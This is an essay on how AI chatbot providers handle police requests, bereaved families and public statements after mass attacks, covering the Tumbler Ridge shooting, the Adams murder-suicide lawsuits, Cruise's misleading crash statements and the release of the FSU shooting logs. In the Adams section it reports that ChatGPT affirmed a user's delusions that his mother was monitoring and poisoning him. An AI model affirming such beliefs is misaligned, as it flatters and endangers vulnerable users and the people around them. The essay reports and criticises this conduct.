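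The meeting on 10 February is poor evidence against OpenAI, since the police had not yet announced the attack or named the attacker. The meeting on the 11th is more awkward for the company, because a search for the attacker's name could have turned up the banned account within minutes. But the representatives discussing an office may not have known about the account, and the premier's staff were not the right people to receive a user's messages. If the representatives did know, they could have asked for a police contact that afternoon.

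The request came about a day after the police released the name. If the attacker acted alone, the delay may have done little harm to the investigation, but OpenAI could not be sure of that before speaking to detectives. OpenAI also seems not to have known whom to call at Canada's national police force, despite having hundreds of millions of users. It later promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. A provider can set up such contacts in advance in every country where it has many users, and can call the FBI if a foreign contact doesn't answer.

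### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for government requests, and all three require valid legal process except in an emergency. Google explains the tiers of American legal process most clearly. It requires a subpoena for basic subscriber details, a court order for other non-content records and a warrant for contents. OpenAI's policy combines the first two tiers. Anthropic refers more generally to "a validly issued subpoena or warrant".

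Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe emergencies in similar terms. Google will consider disclosure if it reasonably believes it can prevent death or serious physical harm, and gives school shootings as an example. Anthropic looks for imminent harm that prompt disclosure may prevent. OpenAI asks the police to explain how the data would help avert the emergency and why they have no time to get legal process. Each policy concerns harm that can still be prevented, so a company that sent a dead attacker's whole chat log to the police days after the attack, with no one else at risk, would have trouble justifying that under its own policy.

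OpenAI and Google may answer foreign legal process directly if American law permits it. Both handle requests about most European users through Irish companies, which apply Irish and EU law. Anthropic's short policy has no separate procedure for foreign requests. For business accounts, Anthropic generally asks the police to approach the customer first. That is sensible for an ordinary fraud inquiry, but after a workplace shooting the customer's administrator could be a witness or among the dead.

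All three also promise to notify users before disclosing their data, except in emergencies or when the law forbids notice. After an attacker's death, the notice may go to an inbox that only relatives or the police can open. None of the policies guarantees a response time.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 demands for content and 146 of 224 for account data, but only one of ten emergency requests. The other nine may have been incomplete or about accounts that didn't exist, so the low figure doesn't prove that OpenAI was obstructive, but it does mean police should not count on the emergency route. Anthropic received two content demands in the same period, complied with both, and had no emergency requests. Requests to OpenAI are increasing fast. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests, 146 demands for content and 620 for account data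 in the first half of 2026.

These reports count requests from governments, so they would miss a case in which the provider approached the police first. The policies also don't cover a provider approaching the police after an attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which covers referrals before an attack. A provider also needs a rule for after an attack, when staff may find an account that nobody has asked about.

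### The first message to the police

A detective who has never dealt with the company needs to know what it has found, how sure it is, whether anyone is still in danger and how to get the rest. Suppose that an American sheriff has named a dead attacker that morning and is still looking for a possible accomplice. The provider might write:

> We run a chatbot and believe the attacker had an account with us. The name, year of birth and town match, but we have not confirmed whose account it is. Please check the telephone number below against the attacker's phone. We banned an earlier account in June over messages about violence and did not tell the police. Because others may be in danger, we attach two messages from last week that mention a second person and a storage unit. We have preserved the conversations, the account data, our staff's notes and decisions, and a record of the model and its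 instructions. To obtain them, please send a warrant to the address below, quoting reference 4471 and listing each of those records. The person named below can answer questions at any hour.

The reference number lets police identify the preserved records without knowing the attacker's email address. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to identify the account unambiguously, and its page on civil requests warns that a name or phone number alone may not be enough. Without the number, police who have only a name could send a warrant that the company rejects, even though its staff have already found the account.

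The detective can use the list of records to decide what to name in the warrant. Company lawyers may want to remove the sentence about the ban, but it should stay because investigators need it to look for other accounts and to understand what the company already knew.

If the police have already ruled out further danger, the provider has to withhold the attached messages, the telephone number and the details of the ban until it receives legal process. It can still tell the sheriff that it has searched its systems since the announcement and preserved any relevant records, and explain where to send a warrant and which reference to quote. Even that hints that an account exists, but it doesn't reveal what the attacker wrote.

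## What families and survivors should be told

Relatives of people killed in an attack usually want to know what the attacker and the chatbot said to each other, what the company knew, and whether it could have acted. They cannot get a warrant, so if the provider and the police tell them nothing, they have to sue or wait for a reporter to find out.

### Learning it from the news

If a parent in Tumbler Ridge first learned from the news that OpenAI had considered warning the police, they would have had nobody to ask whether it was true, and reporters would probably have wanted a reaction. More details came out over the following months, and each new one gives a family reason to wonder what the company is still holding back.

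Press reports tend to quote the most striking lines of a chat, which can leave a family believing that the chatbot talked the attacker into violence when the full record is less clear.

If a company can explain its decisions to a federal minister, as OpenAI did in O'Leary's letter, it can give the families the same explanation first.

### How accident investigators treat families

American aviation law has dealt with this problem since 1996. TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island that July, and relatives waited many hours for the airline to confirm who had been on board while television covered the crash. Congress passed the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act in October.

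The Act's main provision is section 1136 of title 49 of the US Code. After a fatal airline accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, must name one of its employees as director of family support and publish that person's name and telephone number. The director is the families' contact in government and their link to the airline. The Board also chooses an independent charity to arrange counselling and a private place to grieve. As far as practicable, it must brief families "prior to any public briefing" and tell each of them about public hearings. Families may hear the news only an hour or two before the public does, but they hear it from someone who can answer questions.

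A companion provision, section 41113, requires airlines to plan for a free telephone line, trained staff, and a way to notify families before publishing passengers' names. Section 1136 also bars lawyers and potential parties to a lawsuit from making unsolicited contact with families about a claim for 45 days.

A chatbot provider can copy much of this. It can appoint a contact who has the authority to get answers from engineers and safety staff, and who is neither a press officer nor a defence lawyer. It can also brief families before it publishes a statement or writes to a government, and avoid raising settlements in the first weeks. But unlike an airline, which has a passenger list, a provider does not know who the victims' relatives are. The police or a victim support service should pass on the contact's details and let families choose whether to call, because some will want nothing to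 do with the company.

The NTSB's independence is much harder to copy. The airline looks after relatives, but the NTSB explains the accident, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI company that briefs families about its own conduct may soon be sued by them, and their lawyers can usually quote what it said.

Under aviation law, the FBI also takes over the investigation if the attorney general decides that someone may have crashed a plane deliberately. Most of section 1136 then no longer applies, provided the FBI can look after the families itself. After a shooting, the closest equivalent to the FBI would be the police. They could attend the provider's briefing and correct anything they know to be wrong, though they may have their own failures to explain.

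An independent panel on Britain's 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster spent more than two years examining hundreds of thousands of pages, many of them from the police force whose conduct was in question. On the morning of publication in September 2012, it explained its findings to the families before releasing them to the public. A provider could similarly give its records to an independent person, who would brief the families.

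### The dispute over Suzanne Adams's death

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and posted some of the conversations on social media. In the posted conversations, the chatbot affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him. But Fortune (2025) noted that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother.

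Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 11 December 2025, alleging among other things that the company had declined to provide the full chat history. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, the bank's lawyer, Jay Edelson, predicted that the logs would document in detail a pattern of AI helping to target people. He may be right, but the logs may also contain replies that help OpenAI, such as advice to see a doctor. OpenAI's spokesman called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company would review the filings, but his statement gave no reason for withholding the logs.

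Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had relied on a dead user's chats to defend itself against a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. It looks unfair for a company to cite one dead user's conversations while withholding another's, although the two cases differ legally. Raine's parents were suing on behalf of the user, whereas Adams's estate represents the user's victim.

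A dead user's representative may be able to consent to disclosure. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), a case about a dead man's email, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Stored Communications Act does not stop a provider from giving messages to a personal representative who consents on the user's behalf. The ruling allowed Yahoo to share the messages but did not require it to.

Most American states have also adopted RUFADAA, a model law on dead people's digital property. It gives priority to instructions the user left through the provider's online tool, then to the user's will, then to the provider's terms of service. A representative usually has to send a written request, a death certificate and proof of appointment. Unless the user consented to sharing the messages themselves, the representative can normally get only a list of communications and their dates. ChatGPT has no online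 tool for an executor to use, according to the website veda.ng, and few people mention a chatbot in their will.

The model law's definition of protected contents comes from the Stored Communications Act. If that Act does not cover chatbots, a chat log may count as ordinary digital property, which a provider must generally give to the representative unless the user forbade it or a court decides otherwise. Whether the Act covers chatbots could therefore determine what police, courts and executors can obtain.

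In this case the killer's estate has its own administrator, Emily Lyons, who sued OpenAI in federal court on 29 December 2025. She could try to consent to the release of the logs, and if she obtained them, the bank could demand a copy from her. But the two estates' interests may conflict, because Adams's estate could blame her son as well as the chatbot. The families also overlap, since Erik Soelberg is the killer's son and the victim's grandson. He said the companies "have to answer for their decisions" (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025).

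The lawsuits have moved slowly. The bank and Raine's father opposed a plan, supported by OpenAI, to join their cases with other lawsuits over ChatGPT. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy approved the plan on 3 February and paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, lawyers still had to discuss disputed requests for evidence but could not ask a judge to enforce them. Six months later the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

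In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let Lyons's case continue alongside the bank's. He rejected OpenAI's argument that the two were too similar, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Hagens Berman, which represents Soelberg's estate, lists the case as active before another judge, William Orrick. None of these rulings decided whether Adams's estate may have the full logs.

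### From refusal to lawsuit in British Columbia

In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge chat history. "We should all be asking them why," she added. OpenAI declined an interview. It emailed CTV News a statement expressing sympathy and a commitment to "working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials", but the statement, as Weichel quoted it, gave no reason for the refusal.

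The company may have had defensible reasons for refusing. It later cited the Stored Communications Act in court, and the province had announced in July that it would sue, so OpenAI was being asked to help a future opponent. British Columbia also has an interest in how a court answers the questions OpenAI says the case raises about local policing, mental-health treatment and schools. But these reasons for caution about giving records to the government apply much less to a bereaved parent. OpenAI could at least have explained its refusal.

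The parties had also tried mediation, in which a neutral person helps them negotiate. By Premier David Eby's account, OpenAI walked away from it, and that led to 30 new lawsuits (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Mediation could have suited the families because the parties can agree to exchange records in confidence. In California, courts generally cannot admit what people say in a mediation as evidence, so a company can speak more frankly there than in an ordinary meeting.

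Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that teachers and students who survived the attack brought the 30 lawsuits. A lawsuit lets them use discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In an American federal court, the lawyers first meet to plan discovery, and the plaintiffs can then ask for the chat log, the enforcement record and staff messages. OpenAI normally has 30 days to produce them or object. If the two sides cannot agree, a judge decides.

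Families have to bring a claim before they can use discovery to obtain the attacker's conversations with the chatbot. California allows people to preserve evidence before suing, but not to use that procedure to find out whether they have a case. A parent may therefore have to allege that a chatbot helped a killer without having seen what it wrote. Families who settle early may have to accept secrecy as a condition.

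If OpenAI succeeds in moving the families' cases to British Columbia, its decisions and records will probably be harder to investigate than in California. American judges can attach conditions when they send a case abroad, and the families could ask for one requiring OpenAI to produce its records in British Columbia.

The lawsuits have already achieved more than the province's request did. By the time of the December order that The Canadian Press reported, ten months after the attack, the conversations were before the court, so the families' lawyers had probably seen at least some of them.

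### What a protective order allows

A judge can issue a protective order that lets families see sensitive records without making them public. The order limits who may read evidence from discovery and what they may do with it. In the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, people with access to such material may not disclose it without permission or use it commercially, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

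OpenAI argued that these limits did not justify handing over 20 million users' conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang disagreed, citing the order and the removal of identifying details. Removing names would not conceal a well-known killer's identity, but the families want only one person's conversations, which bear directly on their case.

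Some protective orders restrict the most sensitive material to lawyers and experts, so a mother could win disclosure of the chat log and still not be allowed to read it. Her lawyer should ask for an order that names relatives among the permitted readers. In British Columbia, people who receive documents in discovery may generally use them only for that lawsuit, even without a court order.

### Letting families read the chats early

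A provider could offer similar access before anyone sues. Families would learn within weeks what happened, and would be better informed when deciding whether to bring a claim. The objections concern privacy, leaks and the company's legal position.

The attacker's privacy deserves some weight even after death. People tell chatbots about illness, abuse and sex, and other users may confide less if they think strangers could one day read their chats. A provider can reduce this harm by showing only the conversations that bear on the attack or on the attacker's state of mind. But the provider should not be the only one choosing them, since it could leave out conversations that embarrass it. A retired judge, or someone else both sides accept, could read the whole log and choose which conversations to show.

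Leaks are likely if many people receive copies of the log. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge and 27 were wounded. If one household for each victim received a copy, and each of the 35 independently had a 3% chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97³⁵, or about 66%. Families could instead read the log in a supervised room, without phones and with a counsellor available. Some relatives will not want to read it, and the contact could offer them a summary.

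Some evidence from medicine suggests that candour does not invite lawsuits, though company lawyers will worry that it does. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported that after the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation, the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison hospital, and the offers of money may explain much of the fall. After a mass killing, many families will sue regardless of what the company tells them, but a court will probably order it to produce the relevant records eventually, so showing them early mostly changes when families see them. A careless explanation is a greater legal risk than early disclosure, and the company can reduce that risk by presenting the records without arguing about what they prove.

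If the Stored Communications Act does apply, the provider needs the consent of the attacker's representative, or another legal basis, before it shows anyone the chats. If the attacker's relatives do not want to take on the estate, nobody can consent until a court appoints someone. While it waits, the provider can tell families when it banned an account, whether staff considered calling the police, and who made the decision. The Act does not prevent this as long as the provider does not reveal what the attacker wrote, and the provider has little privacy argument for withholding it.

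The people the attacker wrote about also have a claim to privacy and to warning. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), in the stalking case against OpenAI, alleges that nobody warned people named in a user's chats. After an attack, the log may show that a former friend was an intended victim, or it may contain a false and humiliating story about them. The neutral reader should remove such names before the families read the log, and the provider should arrange for the police to tell anyone who may still be in danger.

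## The first public statements

After a provider has told the police what it found and offered to brief the families, it can tell the public a good deal without releasing any conversation. Its staff can check most of the following facts within a few days, using account data and the enforcement record:

- whether the attacker had an account, and whether the police have confirmed whose it was;
- when the user opened and last used each account;
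- whether automated systems or staff flagged it, when, and under which rule;
- whether the company banned it, and whether the user came back;
- whether the company told the police before the attack, and when it contacted them afterwards;
- what the company does not yet know, and when it will next report.

A company should carefully word its reason for a flag or ban. Saying that an account was "banned for threatening a school" reveals the substance of a message, which the Stored Communications Act protects if it applies. "Banned under our rules on violence" reveals much less, though a strict judge might still object. If the company finds no account, it can say so and explain which details it searched for.

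### OpenAI's statements, February to April 2026

Other companies spoke about the Tumbler Ridge attacker before OpenAI did. The Canadian Press reported that on 12 February, two days after the shootings, the gaming platform Roblox said it had removed her account. Roblox had less to explain because it had just closed the account, whereas OpenAI had banned hers months earlier. But Roblox's short statement shows that a company can confirm an account within days. By 12 February, OpenAI was already asking how to reach the police.

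OpenAI first spoke publicly on 20 February, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. It confirmed the ban and said it had considered a referral but decided against one. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes the company as saying it had since "proactively" given the police information about the attacker and her use of ChatGPT.

The statement left out when OpenAI had contacted the police and who had decided against a referral. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, could describe the conduct behind the ban only as "unspecified uses of the chatbot". Readers had to learn from the *Journal* that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeated that detail.

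According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, OpenAI also defended its decision by saying that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example if police arrive unannounced. That is a fair point about referrals in general, but in its first statement after eight deaths, OpenAI gave the public a justification before giving the facts needed to judge it.

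News outlets even differed on the test that OpenAI said it had applied. Q107 reported that the company had found no "imminent and credible" risk, while The Standard quoted the test as a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan for an attack months away would meet the second test but not the first. O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government later used "and". OpenAI had emailed its statement to reporters. If a provider posts the full text on its own website, everyone can check the same wording.

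OpenAI sent the letter of 26 February after federal ministers had summoned the company to Ottawa and said they were disappointed with the meeting. The letter contained two important new facts. The shooter had a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI admitted that it would now refer the account it had banned to the police. But the letter was mainly a list of promises, and it mentioned the second account only in the last one, which was about detecting users who return after a ban. News organisations immediately treated the second account as the more important fact. CFJC Today's headline was *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

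Readers of the earlier statement could reasonably have believed that the attacker lost access to ChatGPT in June. The letter corrected that impression without acknowledging it. The letter did not give the date of the discovery, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had only just found the second account or had known about it on the 20th and let the public believe something false.

In the letter, OpenAI was also vague about the new referral rules, saying only that it had begun changing them "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about the date. If the rules changed in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had time before the attack to review again the accounts it had recently banned over violence. OpenAI did not say in the letter whether it tried to do so. British Columbia's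 premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort".

Sam Altman's apology followed on 23 April, 72 days after the attack and about a month after he promised it to Eby and the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* prints the letter in full. Altman wrote that the three of them had agreed a public apology was necessary but that the community needed time to grieve. The chief executive also said for the first time that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June.

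Altman did not mention the second account or the chatbot's replies, and did not say whether staff had misapplied the old rules or the rules themselves were flawed. A spokesperson would not add anything (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). A company may be right to wait before apologizing, because grieving people may not want to hear from it. But that is a poor reason to delay publishing the facts, since families can choose to read them later.

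### What Cruise left out

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), shows how much harm an incomplete account can do. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped briefly. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

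Early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident and did not mention the other driver, who had fled. Cruise had video that proved them wrong, and its executives became preoccupied with correcting the story. At 12:16 a.m. its communications staff unknowingly drafted a false statement for reporters, saying the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

According to the outside lawyers' report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator that January, an engineer told colleagues in an internal chat channel at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the woman underneath. At six, more than 100 people joined a meeting where it was discussed. Senior leaders then considered amending the company's public statement but decided against it because, one person recalled, "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement."

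Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line that afternoon, and several outlets published it. Cruise also briefed a series of officials that day. It planned to play them a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions, assuming they would understand what had happened from the video alone.

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise presented | What they learned about the dragging |
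|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | An adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about the dragging, according to a Cruise employee |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | The full video, which froze and which an employee paused | Nothing in the meeting; Cruise sent the video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video; the two sides dispute which one | Nothing, according to the DMV, which received the full video on 13 October |
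| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without problems | They saw it, asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Nothing until 19 October |
| Reporters | A clip that stopped before the dragging, and the "complete stop" line | Nothing |

On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to respond, and *Forbes* published the claim the next day. Cruise stopped using the false statement only on 13 October, when a communications employee was about to repeat it and a company lawyer objected.

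### The suspension, the lawyers' report and the penalties

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspends the commercial permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the order, the department had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

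Cruise responded the same morning with a blog post that finally described the dragging. The post also said that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video, but the CPUC did not receive the video until 19 October. In December, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain the missing information and its "misleading public comments" about its dealings with the commission.

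Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what went wrong. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. They gave some weight to Cruise having sent the full video to NHTSA on the first day, which would have been odd if the company was trying to hide it from the DMV. They also recorded second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

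The report is unusually candid for a company document, but it has limits. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, which seems at odds with the lawyers' finding ten months earlier.

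The penalties for Cruise's disclosures came from three authorities:

- The CPUC fined it $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully, according to Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to defer prosecution for three years. U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* lists the publication of the lawyers' findings among the reasons for the agreement.

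These fines total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist (2024). Losing its permits and officials' trust hurt Cruise far more. The chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and the company cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later, though it blamed cost and competition.

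### Why the omission was so damaging

Much of the full story favoured Cruise. Engineers at Exponent, a consulting firm it hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The dragging was much harder to defend, because Exponent also thought an attentive driver would have felt the impact and stopped to investigate. An honest first account could have said that another driver caused the collision and that Cruise's car then made, or may have made, the injuries worse. Cruise left out the second part, so people who later learned of it had reason to doubt what the company said about both the collision and the dragging.

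The missing fact was also the one regulators needed most. Cruise had other driverless cars on the road with the same software, and it later recalled 950 of them. The DMV could not decide whether those cars were safe without knowing what this car had done after the collision.

Omitting a fact also gives a company little protection when many people can expose it. In this case, more than a hundred employees knew what had happened, city officials had watched it on video, and a contractor had photographed the trail of blood on the road.

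The omission was not the only reason for what followed. The DMV also found the cars unsafe, and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging at the outset. Nor is the case evidence of how often partial accounts succeed, since omissions that nobody discovers never become known cases. But after a mass killing, detectives, lawyers, reporters and uneasy employees will all be looking at the same records, so a provider would be unwise to rely on nobody finding what it left out.

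### Speaking early or waiting

One argument for waiting is that early information is often wrong. Cruise's false statement began as an honest mistake, made less than three hours after the accident by people trying to correct other mistakes. An AI company could easily make a similar mistake by saying that an attacker had only one account before it has finished searching for others. It could also identify the wrong person.

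A provider that says nothing can't control when the story comes out or which parts people hear first. OpenAI waited, and a newspaper reported the employees' debate before the company acknowledged the account. When a company confirms only what reporters have already discovered, people will wonder what it would have admitted if they hadn't.

The risk of speaking early depends mostly on the kind of claim a company makes. Staff can check the date of an account ban in the company's records within minutes, but it is much harder to determine whether the chatbot influenced the attacker. Cruise got into trouble by rushing to say how the accident had happened and who was at fault. A provider can publish the ban date early and leave the question of influence open.

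The company should make a public statement as soon as the police have confirmed the account and the families have had a chance to hear first, even if no reporter has asked. A statement full of unknowns will prompt more questions, which the company will have to keep answering, but it would face those questions anyway after a leak.

If the police ask the company to hold back a detail, it can leave the detail out and say that it has withheld something at their request. It should not write a sentence that is misleading without that detail.

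### A model first statement

Suppose that on 3 May a man kills three people at a ferry terminal in the invented town of Port Ellery and dies at the scene. He had used a chatbot. Three days later its provider could publish this:

> **Statement 1, 6 May, 3 p.m.**
>
> The man who killed three people at the Port Ellery ferry terminal on 3 May had an account with our chatbot. The police have confirmed that it was his. He opened it on 12 January and last used it on 2 May. On 20 March our automated system flagged the account under our rules on violence. An employee reviewed it that day and left it open. We did not contact the police about it until 4 May, after they had named him. We have preserved our records. We do not yet know whether he had other accounts, whether our employee followed our procedures, or whether the chatbot's replies played any part in the attack. We offered to brief the families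 before publishing this. Survivors and relatives can call our family contact at any hour on the number below. We will publish another statement by 13 May, even if we have learned nothing new. Any corrections will appear at the top of this page.

The company puts the most embarrassing fact, that an employee saw the account and left it open, in the second paragraph, where readers will easily see it. It does not call its safeguards strong or its cooperation proactive. It also does not name the employee, who may have followed the rules and could face threats.

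Staff might also have found a conversation in which the chatbot urged the man to seek help. The company should leave that out for now. Mentioning one favourable reply would disclose part of a private conversation and suggest that the rest was similar, before anyone outside the company could check.

### Dated corrections

If a provider learns that a statement was wrong or has misled people, it should publish a dated correction above the original text within a day. It should explain what it got wrong, what is true, and when staff found out. It should also leave the old wording on the page, because a silent edit would hide the mistake.

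In the Port Ellery case, a correction might read:

> Correction, 9 May, 11 a.m. On 6 May we said that an employee reviewed the account on 20 March and left it open. A second employee reviewed it on 2 April and recommended telling the police, but a manager decided not to. We found this record at 4 p.m. yesterday and have told the police and the families.

Everything in the original statement was true, but it required a correction because it would have led readers to think that only one person had looked at the account and that nobody had wanted to call the police. Including the time of discovery in a correction lets outsiders measure the delay. Under this rule, Cruise would have had to withdraw its "complete stop" claim by the early morning of 4 October, the day before *Forbes* asked about the dragging. OpenAI would have had to say which day it found the second account.

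The company must also send the correction to everyone who received the original, including any regulator it has reported to. One named person should be responsible for this. Cruise relied largely on a paralegal to handle its crash reports to NHTSA, and he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. Before filing the ten-day update, he asked colleagues for any news of the incident or the injured woman. One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked a database and told NHTSA there were no updates.

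## Disclosing while an investigation or trial is open

When a provider is ready to publish what it knows, the police or its own lawyers may tell it that the case is still under investigation. This can be a good reason to withhold some facts, depending on the harm that publishing them could cause.

### How disclosure can damage a case

Publishing a chat log can warn an accomplice. If the attacker's messages mention a friend who helped, that friend may destroy a phone or leave the country before detectives arrive. Police also withhold a few details that only a participant could know, to test confessions and tips. A published log may reveal those details.

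Publicity can also change what witnesses remember, because people absorb details from the news and later recall them as things they saw. In 1996 Hans Crombag and colleagues reported that 55% of the people they asked said they had seen film of a cargo plane hitting an apartment block in Amsterdam, though no such film existed. After an attack, the witnesses most at risk are probably those who knew the attacker. A roommate who reads the chat log may start to remember an ordinary conversation with the attacker as sinister.

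Jurors may make up their minds before the trial, or read material that the judge would have kept from them. In *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because a local television station had broadcast the defendant's filmed confession three times. Lawyers question potential jurors to find those who cannot be fair, but they miss some. If 30% of the people called have already decided, and lawyers catch nine in ten of them, about 4% of those who pass will still be biased, and a jury of twelve will have about a 40% chance of including at least one biased juror. If only 10% had decided beforehand, the chance would be about 12%.

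American judges nevertheless expect jurors to stay impartial despite heavy publicity. After the 2016 attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, prosecutors charged the gunman's widow with supporting a terrorist group and obstructing justice. Her lawyers' *Motion for Change of Venue* (2017) blamed the media and the police chief's public statements for turning the city against her. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to move the trial. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Change of Venue* reserves the presumption that jurors are prejudiced for "an extreme situation". An Orlando jury acquitted her in 2018, which suggests that the court was right, at least about those jurors.

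The size of each danger depends on what has happened to the attacker.

| Harm | Attacker dead | Attacker awaiting trial | Attacker unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning an accomplice | Serious until police rule accomplices out | Serious until police rule accomplices out | Very serious, because the attacker may read the news too |
| Shaping witnesses' memories | Matters for lawsuits, an inquest or an accomplice's trial | Matters most, since a conviction may depend on them | Serious, because police may not have found the main witnesses |
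| Prejudicing jurors | None in a criminal trial, unless someone else faces charges | Serious until the verdict and sentence | Slight at first, but grows after an arrest |

The Tumbler Ridge attacker died, so the strongest reasons for secrecy would normally have weakened within days or weeks. When an attacker has not been identified, a provider will seldom know that they used its chatbot, but it might if police recovered a phone at the scene. The provider should then talk to detectives before saying anything in public, because even confirming the account could tell the attacker that police are close.

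### How the Florida logs became public

The man accused of the Florida State University shooting could face execution. He has pleaded not guilty, according to WTOP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025).

In a discovery filing on 31 July 2025, prosecutors listed more than 270 OpenAI images and ChatGPT conversations among their exhibits, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. A discovery filing tells the defence what evidence the state holds. Reporters probably got the logs as a result of this disclosure, because Florida's public records law lets prosecutors withhold the files of an active investigation but generally not documents they have given to the defendant.

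WCTV had obtained the logs from the state attorney's office by early April 2026. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that another station obtained thousands of conversations through a public records request. The Florida Phoenix, a news site whose article Orlando Weekly carried, received more than 13,000 messages. OpenAI published none of these records and had no obvious way to stop their release. Any provider that gives records to Florida prosecutors should expect reporters to get them eventually.

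Prosecutors had put only a small part of the log in evidence. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* puts it at more than 200 messages. If that count and the count for the full log measure the same thing, the public could read about 65 messages for every one in evidence. The rest included sexual messages about relatives and a minor, political opinions, and everyday questions about homework and clothes. A judge might exclude much of that from the trial as irrelevant or inflammatory, but future jurors may already have read it. Florida keeps the substance of a confession secret until a criminal case ends, but messages written before a crime probably don't count as a confession, though a juror may treat them as one.

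### The attorney general's investigation

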